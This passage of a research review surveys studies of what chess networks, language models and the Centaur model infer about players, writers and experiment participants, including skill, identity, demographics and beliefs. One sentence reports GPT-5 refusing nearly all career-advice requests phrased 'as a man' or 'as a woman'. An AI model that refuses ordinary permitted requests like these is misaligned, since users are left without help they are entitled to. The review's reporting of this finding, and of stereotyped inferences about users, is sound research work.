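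The 82.8% figure also needs care, because each layer was retrained only on positions in which its own concept mattered for the best move. A layer trained on threats to the piece on f3, for example, could learn to prefer moves that save that piece. In positions selected for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original network in every band except the lowest. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining used a specific concept instead of making the network stronger in general. It also means that selecting the positions supplied information a novice may well lack about which of a position's many features matters now.

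Jiao and colleagues stress that recovering good moves through the final layer does not locate the mechanism that normally makes the play worse. The final layer is the same at every rating and does not receive the rating as a separate input, so whatever normally changes must start earlier in the network. They conclude that their evidence favours the view that Maia-2 uses the same knowledge differently at different ratings, but they do not conclude that this is the only way it adapts to a rating.

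Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked at the earlier layers of Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, which are the units that pass information between squares, and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the computation behind that move is then

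average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect,

where the sums run over all the heads. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth for forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once, increased by between 0.52 and 0.88 layers out of eight. It rose at every step of 100 points. Blunders also came to depend on deeper layers, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though they became less likely. The shift therefore doesn't just reflect growing confidence in good moves. Maia-3 has a different design from Maia-2, but the result supports the warning that the effect of the rating isn't confined to the final layer.

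Litman notes that strong human players also plan further ahead than weak ones. However, a deeper layer does not necessarily correspond to a later move. The change in depth was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

The Maia-2 study also doesn't test planning, because all 172 of its concepts describe the current position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, represents future moves. Probes could predict the destination of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, though only weakly for the seventh. Changing the activations on the squares of later moves also made the network less likely to choose the right first move. If Maia-2 computed fewer future moves at low ratings, its simulated novices would lack knowledge in a more interesting sense. Jiao and colleagues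 leave multi-move planning to future work.

### A trait or a summary of moves

A rating summarizes results, so a network could estimate it perfectly without representing anything deeper about the player. We usually call skill a trait because it stays with a person from one game to the next and affects many kinds of decisions. Karvonen's skill vector fits this description in one respect, because it worked throughout the game even though it came from activations between turns 25 and 35. It therefore behaves more like a single estimate used in many forecasts than like the separate tallies a sceptic might propose.

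The scrambled boards, however, show that the network's skill estimate depends on the quality of the moves in the record, whatever produced them. The first 20 moves were random, yet the probe indicated low skill and the network went on to play badly. This was a reasonable inference from the training data, where people who made such moves usually were weak. A person who knew the moves were random would ignore them when judging the players, but the network had no way to learn from ordinary games to tell random moves from a player's own.

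Time pressure would be a natural way to separate a player's ability from the quality of their moves, because strong players also make bad moves when they have only seconds left. The Maia models can't be used to test this because, as *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) points out, their training data exclude every position after a player first has less than 30 seconds left. A Maia model given a rating of 1500 therefore has no evidence of how such a player moves with that little time.

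Ratings also depend on how long the games last. Lichess keeps separate ratings for different time limits. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that a player rated 1800 in its "rapid" games is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in the faster "blitz" games. A rating measures performance under particular conditions against a particular group of opponents. A model of the player's underlying skill would also have to predict how performance changes with those conditions.

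In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether a player's earlier moves still help a predictor that already has the player's rating. They used Maia-3, whose largest version predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly. In a smaller version, adding the previous seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain in games between weaker players. They suggest that the earlier positions provide information about the player.

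I would expect information about a lasting trait to accumulate, though, and extending the history from 7 positions to 31 made no measurable difference.

Seven positions cover only three or four moves by each player, so the gain may come from something more temporary than skill, such as a player's current plan or a threat the opponent has just made.

### Individual players

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* that players with the same rating differ in ways a predictor can learn. They started from Maia, an earlier set of networks with one for each rating level, and continued training a separate copy on the games of each of 400 players. On new games, these copies predicted their own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best standard version of Maia. The gain depended on having many games from each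 player. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0% for people with 40,000 games, but fell from 52.7% to 49.7% for people with 1,000.

The copies could also identify players. When the researchers ran all 400 on 100 games by an unnamed player, the most accurate copy was that player's 98% of the time. This fell to 95% without the first 10 half-moves of each game, which players often repeat from memory, and to 55% without the first 30. Guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

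A small advantage in accuracy is enough to identify a player. Suppose the right copy predicts 55% of a player's moves and the others predict 50%. In 100 games a player makes about 4,000 moves, so the right copy gets about 2,200 correct and each of the others about 2,000. The standard deviation of each count is only about 32, so chance will rarely reverse the order. Near-perfect identification is therefore possible even when the right copy gets almost half of the player's moves wrong.

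A summary of move quality leaves out much of what distinguishes one player from another. A simple classifier that used only how much each move worsened the player's position identified the right person at most 1.4% of the time. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used the personal copies to identify players from their blunders alone, accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. Players of similar strength make different mistakes, and the copies had learned some of those differences.

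*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network trained to place games by the same person close together. Given 100 of a player's games without their first 15 moves, it identified the player from 2,844 candidates 86% of the time, and it did as well on people who were not in its training data. Among players rated close to 1900 it was right 92.6% of the time, so it wasn't just sorting people by skill. It did much worse on top players, identifying 31% of them from 2,157 candidates.

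This network may have recognised players partly by the positions they tend to reach. Its groupings closely followed players' favourite openings, even though it had not seen the opening moves. When the researchers split one player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two sets were on average as far apart as the games of two different players. A lasting style of decision-making should have kept them closer together. The network was also trained to tell players apart, so its success doesn't show that a network trained only to predict moves would learn the same distinctions.

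Tang and colleagues came closer to that by giving a move predictor a separate list of numbers for each player. They first trained Maia-2 further on many players with long records, adjusting both the network and the lists. For a new player, they then froze the network and adjusted only that player's list. With 20 games from the new player, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. When they skipped the first step, it reached only 51.9%, which suggests that a network trained on rating bands has to learn how individuals differ before it can make much use of a player's list.

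This may help explain a disappointing result in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026). The researchers fitted lists for 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, without first training the rest of Maia-2 on individuals, and average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They argue that accuracy is a poor measure of style, and they also compared the overall distribution of moves, which did distinguish the players. By that measure, adding a search through possible future moves made the models more like their players, but it cut accuracy to 26.3%. They warn that the search may have made the distributions look more alike by smoothing them, without capturing more of each player's style.

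When Tang and colleagues plotted their starting estimates for new players' lists, the points formed a line from weak to strong, with some spread around it that they attribute to style. Strength was the main difference between players in these lists, though not the only one. But the researchers told the network which games belonged to which player and gave it a place to store what distinguished the players, so it did not discover for itself that the games came from different people.

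## Language models: what they infer about writers and speakers

Chess sites rate every player, but most texts come with no comparable data about their writers. To find out what a language model infers about writers, researchers must either use texts whose writers stated their age, sex or education elsewhere, or invent users and choose the traits themselves.

Researchers also have to choose which kind of model to test. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text. They then turn it into a chat model through *post-training*, which uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers. Only base models are pure predictors, but most experiments on this subject have used chat models.

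### Guessing who wrote a text

*Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested the chat model GPT-3.5 on essays people wrote for the dating site OKCupid in 2012. Each prompt contained about 300 words by one person and a question such as whether the writer was male or female. The correct answer came from the person's profile.

| Trait | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer | Accuracy of GPT-3.5 |
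|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Education | 56% | 79% |
| Age (30 and under, or older) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

Removing profiles that contained words indicating the author's sex lowered the model's accuracy at inferring sex by only about two percentage points, so those words do not explain the result. Accuracy was still 80% on student essays that were too recent to be in the model's training data. For sexuality, the model did much worse than someone who always answered "straight", probably because it gave too little weight to how common each answer is.

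Staab and colleagues ran a similar test on Reddit posts in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) and found that larger models inferred more about the writers. According to janus, who wrote *Simulators*, the base version of GPT-4 could identify the blogger Gwern from a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. But Gwern has published a lot online, so the model may have recognised a familiar style rather than inferred the traits of a stranger.

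Models can also be confidently wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six chat models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers: a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old female and a 45-year-old male. The exam had asked, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee chose these answers because their style goes against expectations. The youngest writer's answer is the most formal, while the oldest writer mentions season tickets for ice hockey. Random matching would get each answer right a third of the time.

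Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the older GPT-4o scored between 23% and 35%, although their average stated confidence was between 73% and 88%. DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 trials. The task became much harder when Lee asked for an age without listing the three writers. Even the best model then gave an acceptable estimate for the 17-year-old only a third of the time. An estimate was acceptable if it was a range that included 17 or a figure within three years of it.

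Three texts can't show how often models make such mistakes. If formal writers in the training data are usually older, even an ideal predictor would tend to misjudge this teenager. But an ideal predictor would be less confident when it was more likely to be wrong. For five of the six models, stated confidence was instead either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong.

### Traits in the activations

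Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, looked for representations of users' traits in four conversational models. They created 2,500 short messages in which a user states their sex, race and class and mentions someone with different traits, such as a poor user's rich neighbour. They fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each message.

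They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. In the three larger models, the AUC was above 0.98 for every trait. This is unsurprising because the answer is in the messages, although the probe had to distinguish the user from the neighbour.

A more informative test was to apply the same probes to messages that gave only a name or an occupation. In Magistral, a French model, the probes predicted sex from first names with an AUC of 0.989 and race from surnames with an AUC of 0.984. In Qwen3, a Chinese model, the sex probe's scores for occupations had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States. Correlations between the class probe's scores and hourly wages were weaker, between 0.40 and 0.70.

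A classifier that counted words in the original messages would have no basis for judging a surname or an occupation, so the models connect these clues to the same internal directions as explicit statements. But a model can connect "nurse" with "woman" without inferring anything about a particular person. Researchers had already found such associations in older word embeddings. In OLMo 2, whose training data are public, the probe's scores for occupations correlated at 0.80 with the share of women among the people described in those data.

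Interventions provide better evidence that the models apply these associations to the user. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added or subtracted the direction for race, the predicted country of origin of the user's parents shifted between Nigeria and France. Changing the direction for sex altered the predicted first name. The traits also affected ordinary advice. GPT-OSS suggested dance and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names. GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", but its suggestions still followed stereotypes when the only clue to the user's sex was their sporting interests.

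Asking a model directly about the user can give a different impression. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models for the user's race after messages containing clues that the user was Black. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 answered "Black" 99% of the time when the user said so explicitly. When the only clue was a name, GPT-5.2 gave that answer in 9 to 36% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 5 to 11%. When the clue was dialect, the rates were about 10% for GPT-5.2 and 15% for Llama 3.1, and when it was the context of the conversation, they were below 2%.

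These low rates are compatible with a probe that almost perfectly separates surnames by race. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a user with one surname is Black and a 2% chance for a user with another. This ranks the two users correctly, and AUC measures only ranking. But the model's best guess is "White" for both, and that may be right both times. A probe can therefore detect an inference that never appears in the model's answers.

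### How the estimate changes during a conversation

If a model infers traits from text, its estimate should improve as a person writes more. *Language Models Model Us* describes a 2024 test of this, supervised by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, in which 19 people chatted with a model. The average accuracy of probes for the participants' traits rose from about 55% to 80% over the conversation. But the participants could see the probes' estimates as they chatted, which may have changed how they wrote. Chen, Wu and colleagues later found linear directions for such inferences about users in several other chatbots (*What Kind of User Are You?*).

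Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users say about themselves from the stereotypes attached to their interests. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. Only some began with the user stating their age, sex, race or social class. Each then had six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or personality, which were either neutral or stereotypically associated with some group. The researchers then inserted an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and examined the activations and the probability of each possible ending.

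When the topics were neutral, the models largely retained what the user had said. In Llama 3.1, probes still identified every type of trait with over 90% accuracy at the end of the conversation. The other models were less reliable. In OLMo 2, probe accuracy for age had dropped to 67%, and in Gemma 2, the stated gender was still the most probable ending in only 69% of conversations.

When users said nothing about themselves, the models inferred traits, especially gender and race, from stereotyped interests. Some inferences overrode users' explicit statements. In all three models, for example, stereotyped topics could lead the model to assume a gender that contradicted the user's introduction. The researchers could counter this by pushing the activations along the probe's direction for the stated identity.

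An ideal observer would rarely change its mind in this way. Suppose that one in 1,000 users who introduce themselves as men are not men, and that each of six unrelated interests is twice as common among women. The introduction gives odds of 999 to 1 that the user is a man, and the interests reduce them to 999/2⁶, or about 16 to 1, so the user is still 94% likely to be a man. A model that switches to "woman" is either treating the interests as much stronger evidence than they are or no longer using the introduction.

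### Reading inferences as text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turned activations into text to avoid choosing the traits in advance. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Descriptions earned a higher reward when they led to more accurate reconstructions. The reconstructions eventually accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

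The method helped to explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the method's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user before the message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They traced the problem to faulty post-training data, in which someone had translated the users' messages into English but not the replies. Inferring that the user was really a Russian speaker would have helped to predict those replies, so the model had probably learned to make that inference, which was wrong for real users.

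The descriptions can also contain false details. For example, a text about a royal dynasty may produce a description that names a king the text never mentions. This problem limited a small test of the method, *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten prompts containing one subtle clue that the user was Colombian with ten neutral ones. By the end of the prompt, 78% of the descriptions mentioned a nationality when there was a clue, compared with 20% when there was none. Only 11% of the descriptions for prompts with a clue mentioned Colombia.

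### Do probes find more than word counts?

A model can infer facts about an unknown writer only from the writer's words, so a count of those words may contain the same information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this with six base models and their post-trained versions, using a coarse fact about the writer, whether it was a human or an AI. The texts were German chat messages cut to 25 words, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts.

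The main measure was sensitivity,

d′ = √2 × z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a negative value means that the classifier tends to put the texts in the wrong order. The results for the chat messages were:

| Classifier | d′ | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the average input embedding, before any processing by the network | 1.48 | 0.85 |
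| Probe two thirds of the way through the network (median) | 1.35 | 0.83 |

The probes on deeper layers did no better than word counts. For the newspaper articles and textbook summaries, word counts had an AUC of at least 0.99, so a probe could add almost nothing. In some models, the probes also failed to transfer between types of text. When Laubrock applied probes fitted on newspaper articles to the chat messages, d′ was about −0.5 in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Some of the features these probes used to separate human from AI writing in the articles indicated the opposite in the chat messages.

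Other work also gives reason for caution in inferring from a successful probe that a network represents the writer. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studied networks tuned to recognise academic papers by the same authors. Probes could read features such as word length and punctuation from every layer, even in a network that had not been tuned for authorship. Yet the tuned networks performed very differently, depending on how they used those features. One that averaged all its activations before comparing two passages found 12% of the matching passages among its top 20 results, while one that compared the passages word by word found 49%.

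*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) fitted probes for patients' race on texts that mentioned only a language or country. The probe for White patients pointed towards words about Russia, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the dataset. The probe therefore reflected that group of patients as much as the model's representation of race.

Probes can beat word counts when the answer depends on how words combine. In *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, probes detected whether a text treated a demographic detail as relevant to a decision with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for word counts. But this result concerns the text's framing rather than its author. The evidence that authors' traits can be decoded is weaker than the evidence for chess players' skill, which Karvonen's probe predicted clearly better from the trained network than from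 an untrained one.

### Base models and chat models

In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the activations of a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on blog posts. When they processed each post separately and combined the results for each blogger, the estimated ages correlated with the true ages at 0.83. Processing a blogger's posts together raised the correlation to 0.85, and raised the score for recognising which of five occupations a blogger had from 47 to 54 out of 100.

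They then trained the model further to predict the next word, with each author's posts placed one after another. If modeling the author helps prediction, this training should encourage it. The correlation for age rose only to 0.86 and the score for occupation to 55. The benefit was clearer for estimating the rating that accompanied a review. Before this training, adding the reviewer's earlier reviews lowered the score for film reviews from 58.0 to 55.1. Afterwards, the score with the earlier reviews was 58.5. A base model can therefore contain information about an author's age and still make poor use of the author's other texts.

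Laubrock compared base models with their post-trained versions by asking both whether a human or an AI had written each text. The models' answers contained much less information than the probes extracted. On the same plain prompt, post-training lowered the average sensitivity (d′) of the answers in all six model families, by 0.34 overall. For Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries, d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68. Many models rated the AI texts as more likely to be human-written than the human texts. On the newspaper articles, for example, d′ for Qwen3 fell from −0.36 to −1.01 after post-training.

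A bias towards answering "human" can't explain a negative d′, because it would shift the preference for every text equally. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in that collection used more verbs than the human ones. Even the models that had written the AI messages did badly in a pilot test, where GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

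To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations between base models and versions from the first stage of post-training. From the middle layers onward, copying the activations for the question that followed the text transferred the difference in answers, while copying those for the text did not. This suggests that post-training mainly changed how the models used information about the text when answering. Sometimes the change improved answers rather than worsening them. Several models had answered poorly about whether negated statements were true, although their activations already contained the right answer, and post-training corrected this.

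A small amount of training could also reverse the answers. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of news articles to the data used to fine-tune one base model. Its answers improved on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on the chat messages, as would happen if the model had applied the signs of AI writing in news to chat messages, where the same signs indicate human writing.

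Even an ideal base model might answer questions about who wrote a text badly. It predicts how a document continues, so if the document contains such a question, the model predicts the answer a person would give. Human readers are close to chance at recognising AI-written text, so that answer would often be wrong. The model could still use correct information about the author when predicting the rest of the text. Asking a model about an author is therefore a poor test of whether it uses such information to predict.

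The interventions on users' traits test more directly whether models use this information, and they changed the models' answers about users as expected. But the researchers used chat models, whose post-training may give the user a special role that an ordinary author doesn't have. Laubrock cites earlier findings that representations learned by base models largely carry over to their chat versions. This makes it plausible that base models use similar information, but the evidence that a pure predictor does so is still indirect.

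### What a character believes

A model of a person that went beyond labels like age and occupation would represent what the person believes separately from what is true. Psychologists test for this ability with false-belief stories, in which something changes while a character isn't looking.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then replaces with almond milk. Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and fitted two sets of probes to the chat model Mistral-7B, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor would believe it.

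Many of the model's attention heads contained the truth. Most were no better than guessing for Noor's belief, but a few in the middle layers allowed over 80% accuracy. Word counts alone could not produce a perfect score here, because the right answer depends on a combination:

| | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| "The pitcher contains almond milk" | She believes it | She doesn't |
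| "The pitcher contains oat milk" | She doesn't | She believes it |

A weighted sum of separate clues for "sees" and "almond" gets at most three of the four cases right, so the model must have computed something about how the two fit together.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations towards a state in which Noor falsely believes the statement. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while a random push had no effect. Accuracy on stories where the character knew the truth fell from 95% to 85%. But the share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so the push did more than favour one kind of answer.

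The result for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, is less convincing. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but it did worse on true ones, and the share of cases where it got both right rose only from 37% to 38%. The push seems to have mainly made the model more likely to give the outdated answer, whatever the character had seen.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that language models' representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while their representations of what is true remain fairly stable.

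### How a model finds the belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the computation step by step, mainly in the chat model Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

As the model processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the end of the prompt. It then uses attention to look back to the drink with matching marks and retrieve that drink's own mark, "second". Later, it looks back again, using this mark to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues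 call both of these steps *lookbacks*.

They tested the account with another story that reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied the activations at the end of this prompt into the original one. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the activations there already contained the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original. These activations therefore contained the instruction to fetch the first drink, not the name of any drink.

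When a story states that Bob can see what Carla does, the model adds another marker, which it later uses to include her actions in Bob's beliefs. Changing this marker and the activations that refer to it switched the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink Bob would have seen. The researchers used only stories the model had answered correctly, so their account explains how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails.

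This is strong evidence that the model computes an answer from the story's structure instead of repeating a memorised one. But the mechanism might not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with two other things that can become outdated: a photograph taken before an object moved, and a variable in Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, changing an item in `a` leaves `b` with its old value, whereas after `b = a`, `b` changes too.

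In the chat model Qwen2.5-14B, researchers replaced the output of each attention head in turn to find which heads affected the answer. One group of heads responded to whether a belief, photograph or variable differed from the current state of the world. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects across all heads when a belief became outdated correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for Python variables.

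Sahin and colleagues then took the direction that distinguished outdated photographs from current ones and applied it to stories about beliefs. It shifted the answer by 23.2 logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. The belief direction shifted it by 20.9, and the Python direction by 15.6. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. The belief direction had 68% of the photograph direction's effect on questions about photographs, and 36% of the Python direction's effect on Python. The researchers leave open whether the model also performs some computations only for beliefs.

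A general mechanism can still represent a belief, since in these stories a belief and a photograph both preserve an earlier state of the world. But people's beliefs also combine with their desires to produce actions. Zhu and colleagues tested part of that connection by asking what a character would do next. The push they had derived from questions about belief raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting actions based on false beliefs from 30% to 40%, while a random push raised it to only 31%. The belief therefore had some effect on the predicted action, but Mistral was still usually wrong.

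None of these interventions changed a character's desires while leaving the character's beliefs alone. They support part of the claim of organisation, that a model can separate a belief from the facts. They don't show that the model also represents desires separately and combines them with beliefs to predict actions.

### Characters are not authors

The person who wrote the story about Noor knew about the almond milk, so a model doesn't need to attribute a false belief to the writer to predict the story. It does have to represent what the narrator reveals about Noor. Andreas's thesis is about writers as well as characters, but experiments on third-person stories test only the part about characters.

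Suppose instead that Noor herself writes to the customer, unaware of the swap. She would probably say that the oat-milk cappuccino is ready. A predictor with information about the swap would have to allow for her ignorance to predict this message. But if her earlier messages all mentioned oat milk, a predictor could make the same forecast by repeating the phrase. A useful test would need a case where the writer's false belief leads to a message that repetition wouldn't predict, such as one telling a customer with a nut allergy that the drink is safe.

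Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested how models relate a person's traits to one another. They gave 14 base and chat models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict those people's answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the pattern of correlations between the scales but made them too strong, even after a correction for measurement error. For example, if anxious people are slightly lonelier than average, such a model would predict that they are much lonelier.

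A model of a writer should also account for the situation, because the same person writes differently for a friend and for a teacher. Lee's experiment with the exam answers is a small test of this. A reminder that writers adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points and made another's nearly perfect, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest. Some models could therefore adjust their inference about the writer when reminded, but had not fully done so unprompted.

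Telling the models that the answers came from a community-college biology exam made the best model significantly less accurate, even though this context could explain why a teenager would write formally. The model's response may have been reasonable, because "college" also makes a 17-year-old less likely. These results concern three texts and chat models that had to guess a writer's age. They don't test the claim of adjustment, which would require a model to predict how the same person's writing changes with the audience.

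## Centaur: whether predicting choices amounts to modelling thought

Psychology experiments produce cleaner records than chess sites or the internet, because the experimenter controls the instructions, the options and the rewards. Psychologists have also built many small mathematical models of how people choose in these experiments, which researchers can compare with a trained network. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Centaur, a language model they trained to predict participants' choices.

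To build Centaur, researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They kept its weights fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. They trained these on Psych-101, a dataset they had compiled from 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Each transcript in the dataset contains the instructions, followed by everything that one participant saw, chose and received. In a typical one, the participant chooses between two slot machines, presses C and loses 8 points, then presses B and gets nothing. Training penalised Centaur only for errors in predicting the participants' choices, not for errors in predicting the instructions or the payouts.

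### How well Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur's average penalty on these participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the specialised psychological models. A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

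They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101:

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For these tests, the specialised models kept the parameters that best fitted the most similar experiment in Psych-101. They did badly on the experiment with three slot machines, where random guessing would score 1.10. Centaur also did better than Llama on six further types of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although in one the difference could easily have been due to chance.

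People usually take longer to respond when they are less certain what to choose. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama's. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that this uncertainty is calculated from the same choice probabilities that Centaur learned to match. Any model that predicted choices equally well would predict response times too, so the result adds little evidence about how people reach their decisions.

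### Earlier choices as a shortcut

When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, its input includes the previous 49. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in these earlier choices. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu removed the task from its input, but without the earlier choices it did worse than them on some other tasks.

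A check by Binz and colleagues also suggests this. In two experiments, they had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones, and it then matched the specialised models but did not beat them. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, gave Centaur only the choices, as a list of key presses. It still beat the specialised models on two of four tasks, even though those models had the rewards and options.

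But a predictor can also use earlier choices to infer who is acting, so relying on them isn't necessarily a shortcut. Someone who has taken the safe option nine times out of ten is probably cautious. Binz and colleagues had fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody, so it could adjust its predictions to the rewards a person received but not to that person's unusual caution. Part of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from detecting differences between people. Another part may come from detecting habits such as pressing the same key twice, which reveal little about what anyone wants.

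One way to separate these is to see whether behaviour in one task helps to predict the same person's behaviour in another. Caution should carry over between tasks, while a preference for the left-hand key probably won't. Psych-101 can't be used for this because it doesn't link people across experiments. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, therefore recruited about 600 people and gave each of them tasks from two of four categories. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Psych-101, then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from a record of that person's choices in another. On new participants, they compared this record with a stranger's record and with no record at all. The average penalties were:

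| Task to predict | Same person's record | Stranger's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risk and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Cooperation and fairness | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The same person's record helped most in every category, though in one it helped barely more than a stranger's. A stranger's record would be just as useful for understanding the experiment, so the model must have been using something about the individual.

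This model was trained on linked data, unlike the original Centaur. Asano and colleagues also tested it before the linked training, when it was a smaller counterpart of Centaur. That version also predicted better from the same person's record than from a stranger's in all four categories. However, probes found little evidence that training on Psych-101 had taught it to represent personal tendencies. When both tasks concerned risk or delay, a probe on its activations predicted a person's tendency in the second task from their behaviour in the first with 54.2% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the same language model without Psych-101 training. After the linked training, accuracy rose to 74.9%.

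Training on Psych-101 may have done little to encourage such representations. If the record already contains a person's last 49 choices in a task, a general estimate of their caution adds little to the forecast of the fiftieth. Asano and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their study does not show whether the better predictions depend on what the probes found.

### Misleading instructions

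Liu and Ding also tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task. On the four tasks where it had predicted people best, they either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to output the letter J, whatever else the text contained. They argued that a model that understood instructions would do no better than chance without them, and would always answer J when told to. Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. They concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues in the data.

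The result with the J instruction is hard to interpret because the text still included the participant's earlier choices. If a transcript begins with an instruction to press J but then shows the participant pressing other keys, the participant is ignoring the instruction, and a good predictor should stop predicting J. The first choice in each transcript would be a fairer test because no earlier choices could contradict the instruction. Deleting the instructions has a similar weakness, because a line reporting that someone pressed C and lost 8 points reveals much of the task. Liu and Ding had added the misleading instruction to prevent Centaur from inferring the task from such lines.

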